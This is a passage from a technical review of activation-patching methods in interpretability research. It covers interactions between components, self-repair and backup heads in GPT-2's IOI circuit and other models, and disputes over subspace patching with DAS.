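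The choice of output measure can create an interaction even when the nodes' effects on the logits add up. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, the logit difference is −4 on the corrupted input, and each of two nodes adds 2 to it regardless of the other. Denoising one node raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.12, while noising one node when both are clean lowers it from 0.50 to 0.12. The interaction is zero in logits but about 0.28 in probabilities. A researcher who finds an interaction in probabilities should check whether it also appears in logits.

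### Removing or reporting the interaction

One response is to remove the interaction by ranking nodes on denoising alone. On IOI with pABC sentences, this ranking puts the three name movers at the top. But it leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and the name movers can't reliably select the right name without that signal. Ranking by noising includes all nine but puts name mover 9.6 third from last. Both rankings put the negative name movers at the bottom, so a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring heads will miss them.

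Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They give the example of a study that linked alcohol to more infections with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* among younger people and fewer among older ones. A single average effect of alcohol would hide this reversal. Similarly, reporting only that head 9.9 contributes 0.294 is much less informative than reporting both of its scores, 0.294 in a clean background and 2.575 in a corrupted one.

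Reporting both the noising and denoising effects takes little compute. For one pair of prompts, a noising sweep of GPT-2 small's heads takes 146 runs, including the clean and corrupted runs. Adding the denoising sweep brings the total to 290, and the interaction for every head can then be calculated by subtraction.

Interpreting an interaction is harder. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could match interactions to roles in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by removing whole groups of them. They warn that heads in other models may not have such distinct roles, so an interaction could reflect several relationships at once. I still think there is a strong case for reporting interactions, because a large one shows that a single score is incomplete, even when the cause of the interaction is unknown.

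## Backup and compensation after a component is removed

In self-repair, later components restore part of what a patch removed. This hides some of the patched node's effect, which breaks the third premise of the usual inference. Researchers have found self-repair in models with between 124 million and several billion parameters. They disagree about whether it comes from spare components that start working when others fail, or from components that were already responding to the signal before the patch removed it.

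Most of these experiments remove a component instead of patching in its output from a matched sentence. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, to an average (mean ablation), or to its value on other text (resample ablation, which is noising with a loosely matched or unrelated input).

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while studying the IOI circuit. When they removed the name movers, other late heads wrote more strongly in favour of the right name, and the negative name movers wrote less strongly against it. They called the eight heads that took over the name movers' role "backup name movers".

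Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since measured this in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they set the outputs of the three name movers to zero, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. To find out what made up for the loss, they measured each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit difference without passing through any later component.

| Heads | Direct effect in the intact model | Direct effect without the name movers |
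|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17, so only about half of the recovery came from the backups. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the rest by writing less against "Mary".

Removing one head at a time can underestimate the importance of both the name movers and their backups. Other heads compensate when a name mover is removed, and the backups do little while the name movers are working. When Gong and colleagues removed both groups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

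Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, write the same outputs after the name movers are removed, although the word "backup" suggests a change. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so the removal can't affect what they write. If they matter more afterwards, it's because later components or the final normalisation process the same outputs differently.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement. In their main examples, replacing an earlier attention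 layer's output increased a later attention layer's direct effect. For instance, layer 20 contributed much more after they replaced the output of attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

In a second kind of response, several late MLP layers that had been lowering the score of the preferred answer lowered it less after the attention layer was removed.

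McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a component did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though later components also lose an input they may need. They had trained the model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts. This self-repair can therefore arise without dropout.

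### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text when a researcher removes a single head. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored 0.3 of the 0.5.

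In one experiment, Pythia-1B was run on a million tokens of its training data, and each head's output was replaced in turn with its output on unrelated text. Removing many of the heads with a positive direct effect lowered the logit by less than that effect. The same was true of many late heads in other model families. On average, the model usually recovered only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, from hardly any recovery to better performance without the head than with it. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much removing the head would change the logit.

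This definition works best for heads that act directly on the output. Removing an S-inhibition head lowers the score of the right answer mainly through the name movers, so its "self-repair" would be negative. Rushing and Nanda treat this case as downstream breakage, which they did not study.

They argue that partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A researcher who underestimates one of these important components by a third will probably still include it. This argument is reasonable for average results on ordinary text, but it is weaker for a narrow task such as IOI, where removing all three name movers at once reduces the model's logit difference by only a tenth.

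### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. The first is a change in the divisor of the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls and every remaining write counts for more. If no attention head or MLP layer responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

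where $S$ is the divisor before removal and $S'$ the divisor after it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removal shrinks the divisor enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor has restored 0.29 of the 0.5, because it acts on the whole logit and not just on the head's small part of it.

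The direction of this change was checked for a last-layer attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Resample ablation lowered the normalisation divisor on 91 per cent of these tokens, mean ablation on 99 per cent, and setting the head's output to zero on 100 per cent. In this model the last layer's MLP runs in parallel with its attention heads, so only normalisation could have compensated.

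The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the first component is removed, the later one no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though the later component adds nothing to the logit.

Rushing and Nanda found neurons that work this way in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On tokens where this layer compensated most for the removal of a particular head, the neuron that contributed most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the head was removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the layer's compensation, but they were different neurons on different prompts. No neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

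Negative name mover 10.7 does something similar in GPT-2 small. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts how McDougall and colleagues showed that this head suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting, which they call copy suppression. When a name mover stops promoting "Mary", the model predicts that name less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less. This may partly explain why noising name mover 9.6 alone slightly raises the logit difference.

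### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Anti-erasure components are active in the intact model, so their ordinary effects are visible there. A backup that does nothing until another component fails would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation for this case. The researcher chooses a set of components $S$, such as the three name movers, then measures how much damage it does to remove each other head $u$, first with $S$ in place and then without it. The score is the growth in the effect:

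$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's full list of logits, and its subscript lists the removed components. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has size zero, and tokens to which the intact model assigns very low probability have little effect on the measured size.

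Subtracting the effect in the intact model matters because a head that is always important would otherwise score highly. If $S$ contains one head, the score reflects the cross-interaction between that head and $u$. If $S$ contains three heads, the score also reflects interactions among larger groups, and the researcher doesn't have to measure each group separately.

They also prove that scores measured on single components in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their proof constructs a network with a main path $q$, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant node $n$, all equal to 1. The output is

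$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

and $n$ has no effect on it.

| | Nothing else removed | $b$ removed | $n$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main path present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main path removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the main path works, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, and removing either one doesn't change the output. Gradients can't distinguish them either, because the derivative of the output with respect to $b$ is $1-q$, which is zero when $q$ is 1. Their results differ only in the second row. The proof doesn't cover denoising, which restores a node while the rest of the network is corrupted. If the corrupted input sets $q$ and $b$ to 0, restoring $b$ raises the output to 1.

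To test the method on IOI, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked whether the eight known backups came near the top. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so random guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without the subtraction, scored 0.758. Among the standard attribution methods applied to the intact model, the best was AtP*, a refined version of attribution patching, which scored 0.665.

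The choice of $S$ made a large difference. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 sets most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. The AUC for these sets averaged about 0.40, so disturbing the model by a similar amount was not enough to reveal the backups.

The intact model is more informative than the gap between 0.665 and 0.941 suggests. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers, and got 0.93 without removing anything. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" from the last position gave 0.96. The proof rules out neither method, because the first compares heads with one another and the second uses attention patterns and knowledge of what name movers do. For a well-understood circuit, then, a researcher can find likely backups in the intact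 model, but still needs an intervention to show that they compensate.

The researchers removed the name movers while holding chosen heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't respond. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding fixed the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, only four of which are known backups, lowered it by 0.90. The top eight from AtP* include no known backups, yet holding them fixed lowered it by 1.36. The original list of backups leaves out many of the heads that compensate.

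Results outside this circuit are weaker. The score agreed with how much each head contributed to the repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### The dose axis

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes instead that compensating components already respond to the main signal in the intact model. The signal either suppresses their output or drives it in the opposite direction, and removing the signal ends that effect. A single removal can't test this because it gives only two points, before and after, so the researchers changed the signal in steps.

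They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to the value $v$ gives a dose of

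$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, as in ordinary activation patching.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, beyond the −1 from swapping in the partner's value. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +1.5, which makes the neuron's signal stronger than normal. Mean ablation has a similar problem. For IOI name mover 9.6, the average output gives a dose near 0 on a typical pair of sentences, but a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of pairs.

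At each dose, the researchers measured what a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They did this by swapping in the unit's value from the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recording how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the unit's response to the core, and "own" is its contribution at the halfway point. The paper calls units with a negative slope counterweights and units with a positive slope relays.

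For one neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B, the fitted line for its contribution is $E = -0.015 - 0.032\lambda$. In the intact model, where $\lambda$ is 1, the neuron contributes −0.047, which is slightly against the right verdict. It contributes −0.015 at the halfway point, where $\lambda$ is 0, and +0.017 when the core takes its partner's value, where $\lambda$ is −1. The slope of the fitted line is the same throughout, so the change of sign alone doesn't show that the neuron switched to a backup role. The amount of compensation also depends on the patch, since a full swap changes this neuron's contribution by 0.064 and the halfway value changes it by 0.032.

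Of 81 later units across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers chose the units because their weights raise or lower words like "true" and "false", so the balance of counterweights and relays may differ among other units. The test behind the count of 68 also checked only whether each unit responds to the core, not whether the response is linear.

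Straight lines fitted to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. A straight line is therefore a useful approximation between −1 and 1, although a curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably better. Beyond −1, most responses level off.

The researchers repeated the experiment on IOI, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and the two names swapped between sentences. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly straight response, and all seven slopes were negative. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, while the next largest was −0.13. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it depends on 10.7. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers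 dosed 10.7 along with the core. The count of seven depends partly on the method, since all ten heads had reliable slopes when the comparison value was chosen another way.

### Whether the accounts conflict

In Gong and colleagues' proof, removing the backup $b$ lowers the network's output by $1-q$. This effect is zero in the intact model, where $q$ is 1, and rises linearly as $q$ falls to 0. The backup is both "dormant until needed" and "responding all along", because removing it has no effect in the intact model, but the way it responds to the main path never changes.

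The accounts would differ over a head that stays inactive until the main signal falls below some level and then switches on. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in four equal steps, and the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, and the backups already had some effect at the start, so the results look more like a steady response than a switch. But an average over eight heads could look smooth even if each switched on at a different point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also leaves open the possibility that some components do switch on.

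A negative slope covers two kinds of behaviour, both of which make up for the loss of the name movers. In the intact model, the eight backup heads together push the output towards "Mary", and they do so more strongly once the name movers are removed. Head 10.7 pushes the output away from "Mary" in the intact model, and this effect weakens after the removal.

The two studies disagree more directly about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, its slope is −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. Gong and colleagues also removed name mover 10.0, but this can't have changed what 10.6 writes, since the two heads are in the same layer. The results more likely differ because Gong and colleagues set the name movers to zero and measured the direct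 effect, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* exchanged names and measured the total effect. The total effect includes the responses of later heads such as 11.10, which could cancel part of what 10.6 adds.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results seem to count against backups more generally. Of the four backups that behave most like name movers, three had cross-interactions with the name movers of at most 0.02 in logit difference, so noising a name mover barely changed how much these backups mattered. Gong and colleagues' results make this less surprising. When they removed the name movers one after another, the average damage from removing a single backup rose from 0.046 in the intact model to 0.059 after one removal, 0.083 after two and 0.102 after three. The first increase is only 0.013, which would barely show up in a study of pairs, even though the increases add up across eight backups and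 three name movers.

### How much normalisation explains

Estimates of how much self-repair comes from layer normalisation range from under 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, but they are percentages of different things. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair due to normalisation as a share of the removed head's direct effect and got about 30 per cent on average across many layers, which they treat as a rough indication. They also describe this figure as a share of all self-repair, which would be a different number. For example, if a model restores half of a head's direct effect, 30 per cent of the direct effect is 60 per cent of the repair.

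Gong and colleagues held every normalisation divisor in GPT-2 small at its value from the intact run. The growth in the known backups' effects fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so about a fifth of it depended on normalisation. The average growth for other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, so normalisation had been adding to the apparent importance of heads in general. Because the other heads fell further, the backups stood out more clearly, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

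*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives the lowest estimate, attributing at most 4.5 per cent of the change in a later unit's contribution to the final normalisation. The researchers checked one strongly responding unit in each of three models. All three units' contributions went from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause. But the researchers had replaced the core's value with one on the other side of the midpoint, which needn't shorten the stream and sometimes lengthened it. They say the result doesn't carry over to experiments that delete a component. Normalisation should therefore cause less self-repair when a researcher patches in a value from a closely matched sentence than when they set the same activation to zero.

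## Patching a subspace instead of a whole node

Most of the experiments so far replaced or removed the whole output of a head or a layer. When one output carries several variables, as the S-inhibition heads' outputs do, this can change them all at once. If the network represents each variable along its own direction, a researcher could change one variable alone by replacing only the activation's value along that direction. But the parts of one activation depend on one another at least as much as whole nodes do, because they come from the same input and feed into the same weight matrix.

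### Replacing the value along one direction

Call the input on which the model runs the base, and the input that supplies the new value the source. Let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be their activations at the chosen site, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching along $v$ gives

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_b + (v\cdot a_s - v\cdot a_b)\,v$$

The patch replaces the base's value along $v$ with the source's value and leaves the values along all perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if $a_b = (1, 2)$, $a_s = (4, 7)$ and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the value along $v$ is $3/\sqrt2$ for the base and $11/\sqrt2$ for the source. The patch therefore adds $8/\sqrt2$ times $v$, which is $(4, 4)$. The result is $(5, 6)$, and neither entry matches the base or the source. To patch a larger subspace, the researcher does the same for each direction in a perpendicular set that spans it.

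Researchers usually don't know the direction in advance, so they use DAS to find it. They start with a simple account of how the model might do the task, such as "work out whether the repeated name comes first, then output the other name". They use this account to predict what the model should answer if the position came from the source and everything else from the base. DAS patches along a direction, compares the model's answer with the prediction, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to bring the two closer, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training depends only on the model's answer, so any direction that produces the predicted answer will do, regardless of how it produces it.

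### A patch that works through a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues point out that a patch along $v$ changes the output only if the activations differ along $v$ between base and source and the output responds to changes along $v$. Different parts of $v$ can meet these two conditions. For example, $v$ may be the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum can.

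Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to the output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero despite its weight of 2. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

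| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Value along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the values along the direction are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. The patch adds their difference times the direction, which is $(2, 2, 0)$. This raises the second unit from 0 to 2, and because that unit has a weight of 2, the output rises by 4. Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation, has the same effect, even though this patch leaves the third unit at its base value. Replacing the first two units completely has no effect, even though it also replaces the value along this direction.

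Suppose $v$ is an equal mixture of a disconnected unit vector $d$ and a perpendicular dormant one $r$. The patch moves the activation along $r$ by half the difference between the two inputs along $d$. For a mixture at angle $\alpha$ to $d$, the movement is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This is greatest at 45 degrees, which is the equal mixture, so a method that searches for strong effects will favour such mixtures where they exist.

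### The MLP layer between the heads

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, its output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the matrix's null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the activations along these dimensions has no effect on the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for name order in the neuron activations of MLP layer 8, at the last position. The layer comes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, using names and a template absent from the training data. They measured the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

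| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part in the null space | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

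Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer, but patching one direction within it removes nearly half of the logit difference. The part of that direction in the null space can't affect the output by itself, yet leaving it out reduces the effect by more than two thirds. As expected, the direction mixes two parts of similar size, with lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75. On unpatched sentences, name order changes the activation much more along the null-space part than along the other part. The residual stream direction, by contrast, matches what the S-inhibition heads write. Removing the part of it that the name movers' queries don't read has little effect.

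Using a larger subspace doesn't solve the problem. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activation reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent. Splitting each of its directions into its null-space part and the rest, then patching everything those parts span, reduced it by only 17 per cent. The larger patch had a smaller effect because it replaced the disconnected and dormant parts separately, as in the table row for the first two units of the small network.

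The direction seems to exist largely regardless of what the layer learned. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on the activations of an MLP with random weights, patched it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the trained layer's direction did. They expect such directions in every unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the layer's neurons will usually reflect whatever the stream carries, partly in the null space of its output matrix, and that matrix can write in any direction of the stream. They demonstrated the effect in only two tasks, so the claim that it is common in practice is an extrapolation, though the random-weight result supports it.

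They recommend testing a trained direction by removing its null-space part, measuring how much unpatched activations vary along each part, and patching the whole component. They also recommend training directions in the residual stream where possible, since a patch there acts on the signal itself instead of adding a second one. The next step is to check which components write along the direction.

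### Editing facts

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would switch the model's answer. For example, patching from a sentence about the Colosseum was meant to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation.

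This bears on a method called ROME, with which Meng and colleagues change a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + p\,q^\top$$

For an activation $a$, the edit adds $(q\cdot a)\,p$ to the layer's output. A patch along $v$ adds $(v\cdot a_s - v\cdot a_b)\,Wv$. If we set $p$ to the vector the patch adds and choose $q$ so that $q\cdot a_b = 1$, the edit has exactly the same effect as the patch at the patched token. Every one-dimensional patch in an MLP layer therefore has an equivalent rank-one edit. The edit also acts on other tokens, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the answers.

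Conversely, changing activations along one direction could closely imitate ROME edits in layers 20 to 35, using a slightly more general formula that lets the vector have any length. In the layers where the intervention's success at changing the fact was tested, that success depended almost entirely on the null-space part. Without that part, the intervention closed less than a thousandth of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1.

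Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME can change a fact at layers where activation patching provides no evidence that the model stores it. A dormant direction would explain this. Using a dormant direction is acceptable in model editing, since the aim is to alter the model, but a successful edit is then poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

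Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions are discoveries about how the network represents information, and that a direction can fail the null-space test even when both sides consider it faithful.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with the third unit of the small network. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so a change of $(0, -1, 2)$ does not change the output. The third unit's direction therefore has a part in the null space, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part outside it, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the part outside the null space, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to rule out the unit that carries the signal.

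But this calculation uses a vector about 0.45 long, while the patch formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$, and the patch then adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ to the hidden units. This raises the output by exactly 4, the full effect. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. Even with this correction, the test can't distinguish between directions that affect the output in this network. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, because its part outside the null space is the same after rescaling. Only one direction of the hidden units affects the output here, and the test reduces every direction with an effect to that one. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions that affect the output, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

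Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the calculation. Activations vary along whatever directions the earlier weights produce, and there is no reason for these directions to be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A faithful direction can therefore have a large null-space part, so finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss the direction. They agree that the MLP case will be common, but see it as an ordinary fact about geometry.

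They also dispute that the IOI experiment found anything in the MLP. The trained direction switched the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model does the task correctly about 91 per cent of the time. In their replication, directions switched the answer in about 70 per cent of cases in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They take the low MLP figure to mean that the search failed to find relevant structure. But when they trained a direction on each layer 8 head separately, the success rate was zero for every head, even S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. When several components carry a signal, changing one may not be enough to switch the answer, so a low rate doesn't show that a component has no role.

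For the same reason, Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the change in logit difference. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can make a trivial change look large. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, yet the model's behaviour hardly changes. The objection is fair, but it matters little for IOI, where the average logit difference was about 3.3. Reducing that by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1.

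Wu and colleagues also warn that a correlation between an activation and a concept is weak evidence that the activation has a causal role. This objection weakens the evidence from the plots of how far activations vary along each part of the MLP direction, but not the main argument, which is based on patches.

Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass this test by always making the model give the source's answer, without representing anything general about landmarks and cities. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS as its developers would use it, although the algebra that connects patches to edits still holds.

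The deepest disagreement concerns whether there is one correct way to divide an activation. We can describe the small network with three perpendicular directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and the third unit. The output is then

$$x - x + x$$

with one term for each direction. In this description, the supposedly illusory direction carries a real copy of the input, and the next direction normally cancels it. The patch replaces one copy without replacing the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that more than one causal account of the same network can be correct. Makelov and colleagues had themselves shown that another choice of axes makes $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ the direction that carries the signal, with one of the other two disconnected and the other dormant.

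They had also considered cancellation as an explanation of the MLP result but thought it unlikely, because such directions exist even with random weights and it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating heads contained strong signals that almost exactly cancelled. They also argue that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units because these components tend to do different work. In GPT-2 small, a change of axes that made the MLP direction carry the signal would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

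The two groups' measurements largely agree, so the remaining dispute is about what it means for a network to use a variable. If it means that changing the activation along a direction changes the answer as intended, the MLP direction qualifies to some extent. If it means that the variable helps produce the answer on unpatched inputs, two signals that always cancel contribute nothing. Researchers generally use activation patching to find out what produces a behaviour, so the second meaning is usually the relevant one.

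### When a part has more effect than the whole

A trained direction often changes the output more than whole-state patching does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a preprint, explain when this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure, which gives its rate of change along each direction. If the output is close to linear over the range of the patch, patching along a unit vector $v$ has the effect

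$$e(v) \approx (w\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta)$$

The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number. In the small network, the three directions have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole-state effect of 4.

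Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Suppose changing the input shifts the activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, as does patching along the direction of the change. But patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because this patch also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second axis, where the activations for the two inputs don't differ. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, because it moves the activation the same distance in the opposite direction along that axis.

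The direction halfway between the two vectors always has the largest effect. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the maximum as a multiple of the whole effect is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

For the small network, $\cos\theta$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, so patching the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of patching the whole activation. This is a larger effect than patching either the third unit or the illusory direction. A search for the largest possible effect would therefore miss the unit that carries the signal.

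DAS usually comes close to such a search. Its standard training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, so it keeps rewarding larger effects even after the patch has matched the effect of changing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout, the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. Nothing bypasses the readout, so replacing it completely has the same effect as replacing the input. They call this the total effect and measure it as a change in the difference between two logits.

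In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a short film review with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Patching the direction DAS learned at the readout had 3.0 times the total effect. Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. The typical excess is about what the geometry predicts. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect.

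The researchers then kept the network, the inputs and the site the same and changed only the objective. Starting from the same random directions, they trained DAS to match the total effect of each pair of inputs instead of making the desired answer as likely as possible. The effects of the resulting directions differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0 per cent, so most of the excess came from the objective.

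They also checked whether the reference was too low because a second variable had pushed the answer the other way. Some grammatical tasks changed both the number and the identity of a noun, as in "senators" and "minister". When the researchers changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations they tested. A second variable is therefore an unlikely explanation in these tasks.

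### Whole-state patching as a check

At most sites inside the network, information can bypass the patch, so researchers have to measure the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 sites in six small models. Each site is one layer's residual stream at the end of one region of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the sites. In the film review task, for example, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching along the DAS direction produced 86%.

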